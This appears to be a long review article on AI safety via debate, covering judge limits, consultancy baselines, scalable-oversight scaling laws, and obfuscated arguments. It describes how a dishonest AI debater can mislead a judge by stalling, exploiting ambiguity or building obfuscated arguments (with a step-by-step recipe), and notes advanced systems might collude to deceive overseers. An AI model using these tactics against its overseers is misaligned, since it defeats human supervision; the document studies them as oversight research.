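The judge's opinion can also swing with each new fact. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three switches is on, and the judge thinks each switch has a 10% chance of being on. All three are on, so the answer is yes. The judge initially thinks "yes" is 24% likely. Seeing one switch on raises this to 82%, seeing a second lowers it to 10%, and seeing the third raises it to 100%. In a one-round debate, the result depends on who speaks last. If the debater arguing for yes speaks last, the judge ends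 at 82%. If that debater speaks first, it does best to reveal something irrelevant, and the judge stays at 24%.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the speaking order changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

A dishonest debater can also stall. Bob might point out that the manufacturer recalled this model of machine, and Alice would have to use a turn to show that someone has already repaired this one. Some accusations take several turns to answer, so Bob can use up the debate without saying anything false.

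### How much the judge can take in

These failures come from the judge's limited patience. The same limit matters when the debaters are simply listing pros and cons. Suppose a claim starts at even odds. Six weak points favor it, each doubling the odds, and two strong points count against it, each dividing the odds by four. A judge who heard everything would put the odds at 64 to 16, or 80% likely to be true. Each debater leads with its strongest points:

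| Rounds | Odds for the claim | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 16 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 to 16 | 50% |
| 6 | 64 to 16 | 80% |

A case made of many small points loses a short debate to a case made of a few large ones. Speaking order doesn't matter here, and the judge's error depends only on the evidence each side had no time to present.

Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge who can't absorb a whole feature at once. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature's value, which halves the range of possible values. If the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on, then the error after N rounds is at most L / 2^⌊√N⌋, where L is the most the answer can vary and the brackets mean rounding down. If L is 1, the error is at most 1/4 after four rounds, 1/8 after nine and 1/16 after 16. So a judge can get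 close to the truth without hearing everything if a few features matter much more than the rest.

Both debaters already play perfectly in this model, so making them more persuasive can't help, but a more patient judge or better rules can. Real debaters and judges are much less perfect, so we can't use the model to estimate how often its failures occur in practice. Still, it suggests that debate should work well when one short, checkable fact settles the question, as a quotation from a story often does.

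### Early experiments that found no benefit

The first experiments on QuALITY found that debate didn't help people. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for a right or wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three short excerpts as evidence. Online workers then had 90 seconds to pick an answer, with access to the whole story. They were most accurate when they had the story and the excerpts but no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone.

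Neither writer had responded to the other, and the researchers suspected that rebuttals were needed. So in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers attack the existing arguments. This time the researchers used the 16 best of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes for each verdict and allowed them to abstain.

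| What the judge had | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, excerpts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Raising the penalty for wrong answers made judges abstain more, but the arguments still had no effect. Reviewers rated arguments for the right answers higher than arguments for the wrong ones, so poor work by the honest writers does not explain the result.

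These judges could look at the story and already had the relevant excerpts, so the arguments gave them little new information they could check. Similarly, Khan and colleagues later found that their model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. In the later QuALITY experiments, the judge had no access to the story or its quotations except through the debate.

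### Taking away the hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 whether the QuALITY results carry over to other kinds of question. They used nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't. Five more covered math, logic, science and general knowledge with no hidden article, and the last used images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models took turns as judge. This is how debate compared with the judge answering alone:

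| Judge | Debaters have a hidden article | Text questions, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The researchers think GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges for questions where nothing is hidden from the judge. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro a little or not at all.

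They also calculated Elo ratings for five debaters, as Khan and colleagues had done. Every debater had a higher rating when it defended the right answer, whether or not the debaters had an article hidden from the judge. With a hidden article, this gap seemed to grow slightly as the debaters' overall rating rose, and judge accuracy rose too. Without one, there was no clear trend in the gap, and the judge was about equally accurate whichever debater was arguing.

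These ratings are limited evidence for two reasons. The researchers used only opening arguments, so neither debater could rebut the other. Most of the comparisons are also between different models. In the one comparison within a model, having Gemini 1.5 Pro choose from four drafts instead of writing one seems to have raised its rating without significantly raising judge accuracy.

To find out why debates fail, the researchers read 24 transcripts in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from a set of logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. Often the honest debater had identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge had failed to use that information. In the other 12, from a test of common misconceptions, the most common errors involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

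Arjun Panickssery, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Jackson Kaunismaa got similar results in a 2024 replication on school math problems. They generated a wrong answer and proof for each of 100 problems, then had seven models debate in front of four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone. Debaters with higher Elo ratings didn't make the judges more accurate.

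GPT-4o never rated higher than fifth of the seven debaters, even when it was the judge, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came first with two of the four judges. Winning these debates evidently had little to do with being good at math. Judges also tended to favor debaters from their own model family. If persuasiveness on a task has so little to do with skill at it, there's no reason to expect judges to learn more from persuasive debaters.

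People may benefit more than AI judges do. The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues used claims about little-known technologies, with no hidden text and no software to verify quotations. Human judges went from 41% accuracy before a debate to 58% after it, compared with about 50% after consultancy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The people had more to learn from the debaters than the AI judges did, but their accuracy after debate was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

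### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to determine when debate works without hidden text. It uses proposer-critic debate, in which both debaters are stronger than the judge. The judge can see the problem and the proposed solution. The study compares this with open consultancy, where the proposer explains its own solution and nobody criticizes it.

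The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. A program could check every answer, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

They measured the judge with macro-F1, a score that punishes a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For the label "correct", F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a correct answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a miss is a correct answer that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its F1 for "incorrect" is zero. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76. A gain in macro-F1 can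 therefore look much larger than the gain in accuracy.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked the answer itself: consultancy | Judge checked the answer itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
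| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes could be due to chance. With simpler instructions to the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the proposer for a mistake.

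Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough for debate to help.

The judge must also check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, it nearly always had. In the other two, the judge did much less of its own checking once a critic was present and tended to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

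This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it, as the researchers acknowledge. The two conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. The judges that failed were also among the weaker models, so general ability could explain the pattern.

A follow-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*, raises more doubt about the second condition. It added math problems, bringing the total to eight combinations of task and models, and reported gains in five. For the larger Qwen pairing, where debate had helped, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the difference. But the researchers concluded that the judge was probably mostly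 just accepting the critic's opinion, even though they had told it to check.

If so, debate worked in these experiments because the critic was usually right and had no reason to lie. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a debater has to defend something false. A commenter named Julian objected that this setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" (a judge with extra help) and said researchers need to test debaters who are really opposed. The team agreed that its version isn't adversarial and said it wants to train debaters in both adversarial and non-adversarial versions.

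Julian also suspected that macro-F1 favored debate, because it gives a higher score to a judge who splits its verdicts more evenly, even if the verdicts are random. The team replied that on the programming problems this effect would account for about one point of the larger Qwen pairing's gain. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the same as the truth advantage: the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Based on their published balanced accuracy figures, it rose by 26 to 29 points in the three original successes and by about 12 points in the two new ones on math.

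One of debate's gains in math disappears when the baseline is a judge who sees only the proposer's answer. With gpt-oss, macro-F1 was 0.746 for debate and 0.682 for consultancy, but 0.750 for this baseline. The proposer's explanations had misled the judge, and the critic only corrected for that. In the other four successes, debate also beat the answer-only baseline.

The judge did just as well after reading the critic's opening statement as after a full debate. On the successful pairings in the first paper, the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. The theory behind debate depends on opponents narrowing a dispute until the judge can settle it, and these experiments showed no sign of this. But they measured only how well the judge labels answers, and further rounds might still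 matter in training.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

How good debate looks depends on what it is compared with. In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argues that standard consultancy is an unfairly weak baseline because a coin flip decides which side the expert argues. He argues that researchers should instead train the expert to be as convincing as possible and then let it choose its side.

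This could work even if the expert is willing to deceive. If the true answer is easier to argue for, an expert that wants to win will choose it, and the user can take that choice as the answer. Roger thinks this could sometimes beat debate. Suppose a judge finds arguments for the right answer slightly more convincing on average, but its reactions vary a lot from one argument to the next. This noise would often make the wrong side win a debate. An expert that can't predict the noise would always choose the right side, because that side has the better chance. Roger admits that the assumptions are unrealistic, including the one that hearing both sides doesn't change how convincing each one is.

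Akbir Khan objected to this assumption. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept it, but a judge who saw both would have to compare them. If the false argument is more convincing on its own, an open consultant optimized to win will always choose it. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better with very smart AIs, but said that when this starts to matter is an empirical question.

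A researcher who worked on the original consultancy experiments defended using a coin flip to assign the consultant's answer. If an expert is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be 90% accurate without supervising anything. Starting from 50% makes it easier to see how much the judge learns. By this argument, open consultancy should be compared with open debate, where a debater also chooses its answer.

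In Kenton and colleagues' comparison, the expert chose the right answer 88% of the time on questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% on the other text questions and 71% on questions with images. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to agree with the expert when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often. Open debate did not improve overall accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

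An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the expert is right on 84 of 100 questions:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 95% | 81% | 0 points |
| Open debate | 85% | 50% | 79% | 35 points |

Someone who only wants an answer would do slightly better with consultancy than with open debate. But consultancy's verdicts would be useless for training, because they reward wrong answers as often as right ones. Open debate is better for training, even though its judge is less accurate.

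Neither side has fully tested Roger's proposal. He told Kenton and colleagues that he wasn't surprised the judge failed to catch an expert who believed something false, because he sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes. He most wants to know whether an expert trained to be convincing learns to argue for what it believes or for whatever is easiest to defend.

Another baseline is double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments from a separate consultant for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a version where each side speaks only once, so the judge sees the same format as in a debate. Judges were still more accurate with models trained to debate, so the benefit didn't come only from hearing both sides.

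### When the debaters outgrow the judge

A critic far more capable than the judge easily meets the first condition that Elasky and colleagues describe, but the judge may no longer be able to check the critic's claims. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how supervision changes as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to catch or correctly judge another: debate, finding a hidden traitor, spotting sabotage in computer code and stopping a simulated AI from escaping.

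For general ability, they used each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. On three of four sets of debate questions, including QuALITY, stronger models were better judges. The debaters' general ability made little difference, and two equally strong opponents seem to have cancelled each other out. Stronger dishonest debaters didn't fool the judge more often, but stronger debaters also didn't make the judge more accurate, although they had in Khan and colleagues' study. Each set had only 20 questions, so a modest trend in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

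Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised system were 400 Elo points ahead, enough for people to prefer its answers about 91% of the time. They allowed the weak model to supervise a slightly stronger one, which would supervise a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply: two steps that each work 75% of the time succeed together only 56% of the time. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimates were:

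| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the traitor | 13.5% |
| Spotting sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Stopping the escape | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do by far the best, but a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate therefore implies that a judge this far behind learns almost nothing, and the estimate moves closer to 50% as the gap widens.

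The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models' ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no judge in the experiment was more than 274 points behind the debaters. The researchers assumed that the trends they saw would continue in a straight line. They also assumed that debaters would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

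## The case that some false arguments cannot be refuted in debate

In the logic-puzzle debates that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2024, the honest debater often found the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. The problem is worse when the honest debater is certain that the other side's conclusion is false but can't say which step of a long argument is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who studied debates between people at OpenAI, concluded in 2020 that a dishonest debater could often create this situation, and they knew of no rule that would prevent it.

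If some false arguments cannot be refuted in debate, truth has no advantage in debates that depend on them, however persuasive the debaters become, because the honest side cannot show the judge what is wrong with them. It is fairly clear that such arguments can exist, but much less clear how often AI debaters would come up with them.

### Physics debates between people

In early 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, described experiments in which people stood in for the AIs. The debaters knew more physics than the judges and argued over problems from a book called *Thinking Physics*, which need little math but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

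The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set a fixed target because they thought honesty needed a clear, systematic advantage, which a small improvement over some baseline wouldn't show. Their first debates, in free text, didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

So they looked for ways in which the dishonest side was winning and changed the rules to stop each one:

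| Problem | What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Ignored questions or pretended not to understand them | Each side lists its claims, the next round covers one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Ambiguity | Used a phrase in two senses and defended whichever suited it | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment it used the phrase |
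| Misleading implication | Made true claims that together suggested a false answer | The debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
| Stalling | Kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs a little of the debater's score |

Ambiguity was the hardest of these to fix. In one debate, a debater said that when the air inside an iceberg escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The iceberg does displace more water if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but if it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change and nothing spills. The debater could use the first meaning when its opponent challenged the sinking and the second when its opponent challenged the spilling.

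The new rule, called cross-examination, takes away this freedom. An earlier copy of an AI debater doesn't know which meaning will be useful later, so it has to commit to one or risk contradicting itself. People can't be copied, so in one version for human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

### The problem they could not fix

Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to imply higher pressure in one pipe and therefore a longer squirt. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

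The honest side still had the perpetual motion argument, and a judge might have found it more convincing. But the researchers didn't want to depend on that. They wanted the judge to decide one small claim, because comparing two large arguments is difficult for someone who doesn't know the subject.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the general problem. An obfuscated argument has four features:

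- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument has so many steps that a random search probably won't find a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

An honest debater who cannot find the flaw in a false argument can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. This can happen with a long computer program. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of code that fails in a way neither its author nor the opponent can easily identify.

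Barnes and Christiano also explain how a debater could build such an argument without knowing where the flaw will end up. Suppose it has to defend a false claim, F. It picks some statement A that it thinks is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two claims imply F, so one of them must be wrong. The second is wrong if A is true, and the first is wrong if A is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack.

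The debater then defends each claim in the same way. To support A, it picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both new claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Each round doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is still false. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 claims are true.

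In the prime-counting game, Bob could always tell which half of the range contained the extra prime. Here, the honest debater has to guess at each of the ten splits, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

Real debaters don't argue in formal logic, so Barnes and Christiano give a looser recipe for ordinary language. The debater chooses a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has many false claims to use in its argument. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

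### Why an honest argument can look the same

A judge who refused to trust long arguments that nobody has fully checked would also distrust the arguments for some true conclusions, because some of these need long arguments in which one bad step would ruin the whole case. An honest debater's opponent can claim that such an argument has a flaw somewhere but admit that it can't find the flaw, which is exactly what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

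Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. When they wrote, nobody knew the two primes, but a computer can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater runs a primality test on RSA-2048, finds that the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who knew which one to attack at every stage could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range into smaller pieces, nearly all of which contain no factor. It can also claim that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake, while admitting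 that it can't locate the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments are so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number. If so, the judge should treat the failure to find a mistake as good evidence that the proof is correct, and give very little weight to the failure to find a factor. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof isn't very long.

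So the definition must also require that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. The honest debater may fail to do so because the opponent would not have found the flaw, because it doesn't know whether the opponent would have, or because it knows the opponent would have but can't explain why to the judge. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

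They considered two other ways to recognize an obfuscated argument, and neither seemed reliable. One is to check whether the argument follows the reasoning that would lead someone to the conclusion. But an honest argument can fail this check too, because an expert may reach an answer by intuition and then have to construct a much longer argument for a judge who doesn't share that intuition.

An obfuscated argument is also long and depends on every step being right. Honest arguments about physics had the same problem, and one already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If an argument has 30 independent steps that must all be right, a judge who is 99% sure of each should be only 74% sure of the conclusion,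 and a judge who is 96% sure of each should be only 29% sure.

### A careful judge doesn't help

Here is an invented example. An argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that it is sound and a 50% chance that exactly one step is wrong. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds nothing wrong. If there is a bad step, ten checks will miss it 99% of the time, so the judge has learned almost nothing. The chance that the argument is flawed is now

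0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) = 49.7%

More checks help very slowly:

| Steps checked, all correct | Chance that the argument is flawed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 49.7% |
| 100 | 47.4% |
| 500 | 33.3% |
| 900 | 9.1% |

The argument is hard to assess because it has many steps and a single error is enough to invalidate it. If a false argument had to contain 100 bad steps instead of one, ten checks that found no error would reduce the chance that the argument is flawed to about 26%, and 50 would reduce it to less than 1%.

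The 1,000 steps stand for any argument with more steps than the debaters and judge can check. An AI could check 1,000 short steps, which would solve the problem at that length. Faster AI systems can check longer arguments, but they can also write longer ones.

The judge in this example isn't swayed by style or confidence, and 49.7% is the correct conclusion from its evidence, so this isn't judge hacking. Word limits, better instructions or a wiser judge may prevent judge hacking, but they would not help the honest debater find the flaw. The honest debater argues as well as it can, but it loses its advantage because finding the flaw would take more computation than it has.

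Making both debaters more capable doesn't obviously solve the problem. In self-play the debaters are copies of one model, so if the honest one can search a longer argument for flaws, the dishonest one can probably produce a longer argument. The honest debater's chances improve only if the ability to find flaws grows faster than the ability to hide them.

The judge still has to give a verdict. If it accepts long arguments that nobody has refuted, dishonest debaters will win with obfuscated ones, and debate will lack "soundness", the property that false answers can't win. If it rejects them, true answers that need such arguments will lose, and debate will lack "completeness", the property that true answers can win. In a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes said she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled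 by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then debate can't supervise an AI whose true answers need such arguments.

### What a judge can still verify

The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for anyone to write out. They never expected real debaters to have unlimited power, but they hoped that an AI's learned shortcuts would let it navigate a huge argument and show the judge the parts that mattered, as long as a person could understand each step.

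They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a feasible amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but must write down one proof of manageable length. Arthur doesn't trust him and checks the proof on an ordinary computer, which may make random choices and has a small chance of error. In a debate, the proof corresponds to an argument that the debaters could write out in full.

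A reader suggested to Barnes and Christiano that each debater write out its full argument at the start, so that its opponent could quote from the text and demand support for any unsupported sentence. The reply was that this works, and is probably close to how people would run debates in practice, but that it only covers arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano also note that a complicated debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step, because both sides could write out their arguments and an AI trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

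A longer argument can also be trusted if it could be wrong only by containing many flaws. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose a debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of those 66 papers must be wrong or fail to support it, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If the debater instead says that 50 do, a single bad paper is enough to defeat the argument, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

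Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough for debate. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write a reasonably short argument that would make a layperson equally confident. Experts use concepts that pack a lot of reasoning into a few words, and they trust those concepts because of experience.

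AI systems are likely to have a lot of knowledge of this kind. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Barnes told Filan that the model could defend the rule in a debate by saying how well it did on each half of the training data and inviting its opponent to dispute one of the two claims. But neither debater will remember the results in that much detail, so the opponent can't tell which half to challenge, even if it has good reason to doubt the rule.

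### Can the honest debater show that a flaw would have turned up?

In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater can point out that one task is much easier than the other. Another reader suggested generalizing this, so that an honest debater who suspects obfuscation starts a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The response was that this is the obvious next step, but that the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will be messier than another simply from having solved many similar problems.

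Barnes told Filan that if she were judging a debate about mechanics, she might notice that a dishonest argument looked "a bit fishy", because arguments based on energy are usually simpler than arguments based on forces. In a debate about quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Judges may therefore be worst at recognizing obfuscation on the subjects where they most need the debaters' help.

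By 2025, Barnes saw two ways the problem might turn out to be manageable. One was that someone might design rules that reveal whether the debaters would easily find a flaw in an argument if it had one. Apart from length, she thinks the ease of finding flaws is the important difference between the proof and the factoring argument, because the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them check a step of the proof quickly but nothing similar for finding factors. Such rules would let the judge trust some long, fragile arguments. They still wouldn't cover everything a model has learned, because some of it may have no supporting argument that a person could understand.

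### Does the problem appear in practice?

Obfuscated arguments may instead be rare. The evidence that they are common comes mostly from a small group of people debating physics. Barnes acknowledged to Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can produce them at will. The team wrote some of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that someone could become good at making them with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". So a better physicist might have found flaws that the people who built the arguments could not.

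Barnes later said, in the Brown-Cohen and Irving discussion, that her recipe plausibly fails for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized. The recipe requires a supply of relevant statements that both sides find about 50% likely, and there may not be many of these if the debaters know the subject well and their beliefs fit together. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence.

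She hopes that for most things the debaters know, there is a short and robust honest argument. But she thinks exceptions are easy to find, and mentions Christiano's example of translation without supervision. A model that learned a language only by reading large amounts of it, with no translations to compare, might translate well but still have no short argument that a particular translation is right.

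The human experiments could understate or overstate the problem for AI. AI systems may find it easier than people do to construct obfuscated arguments, but they can also check many more steps, and an AI's opponent is normally a copy with the same knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, who by 2025 was at the UK's AI Security Institute, said that the theory needs some guarantee that debaters are matched in this way. If one debater is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to make arguments that its opponent can't answer, even if it knows exactly where its own argument fails.

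Experiments with language models have not settled this question, because most of them gave debaters little room to obfuscate. In the QuALITY debates, a dishonest debater couldn't fit hundreds of steps into three short arguments, and the honest one could usually refute it with a quotation. The math and programming problems in later studies have answers that a computer can check, and a critic can usually read a proposed solution line by line. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues list extending debate to "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check, as future work.

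The critic failed in some cases in these studies, but those cases are not clear examples of obfuscation. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the pairings where debate didn't help. In an obfuscated argument, the critic knows that the answer is wrong but can't find the error. To detect this, researchers would have to measure separately whether the critic knows that the answer is wrong and whether it can find the error.

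Researchers who work on the theory still treat the problem as serious. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI trained by debate is safe, calls obfuscated arguments the "primary failure mode" for one of its central claims, that a debate gives the same result as working through the entire argument would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that an honest debater facing such an argument can do no better than guess at random, and describes avoiding the problem as an active area of research. Both documents cite the 2020 work, so they add no new evidence that the problem happens often.

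### What experiments would count

Irving agreed with Barnes that the question needs better experiments. In the Brown-Cohen and Irving discussion, he said the experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so researchers hadn't looked closely enough at the details. His team wanted more experiments with people, and question sets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

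Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage closely with the debates, and a high standard for success, such as judges reaching the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers more often ask whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. This takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and therefore shallow. Irving said a high standard was one thing that set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

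Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy, slightly below the 2020 target of more than 90%, though that would rightly count as a success in a study designed around baselines. But if some of the remaining errors came from a strategy that a trained debater could learn to repeat, training would make them more common. High average accuracy doesn't rule this out, so someone has to examine the failures.

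Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, was more optimistic about how well AI systems apply what they learn on checkable questions to looser ones. He thought the practical question was how many resources it would take to make this more reliable by training with debate. To find out how often robust arguments exist, he suggested debating questions like "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge.

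A dishonest debater could answer with a different proof that uses an unusual technique but is entirely correct, so checking its steps wouldn't help. The honest debater would have to explain why a textbook author would find one proof more natural than another, which depends on the kind of experience that is hardest to put into an argument. Pfau thinks this would be a reasonable stand-in for advice about research, though he says it is unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

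## Can better debate rules defeat obfuscated arguments?

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano knew of no rule that would stop obfuscated arguments, but one may exist. Better rules could restore truth's advantage if the problem came from the rules they were using, but if it comes from debate itself, more skilled debaters and more careful judges won't help.

Theorists have since designed rules under which obfuscated arguments lose. Some true arguments lose under them too, and a proof from October 2026 suggests that this is partly unavoidable. So the value of these rules depends on how many real questions have true arguments that can win under them.

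### Writing out the whole argument

The simplest way to stop a debater from hiding a flaw is to make it write everything down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate that works like this:

1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning. Where a step depends on human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
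3. The judge checks that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

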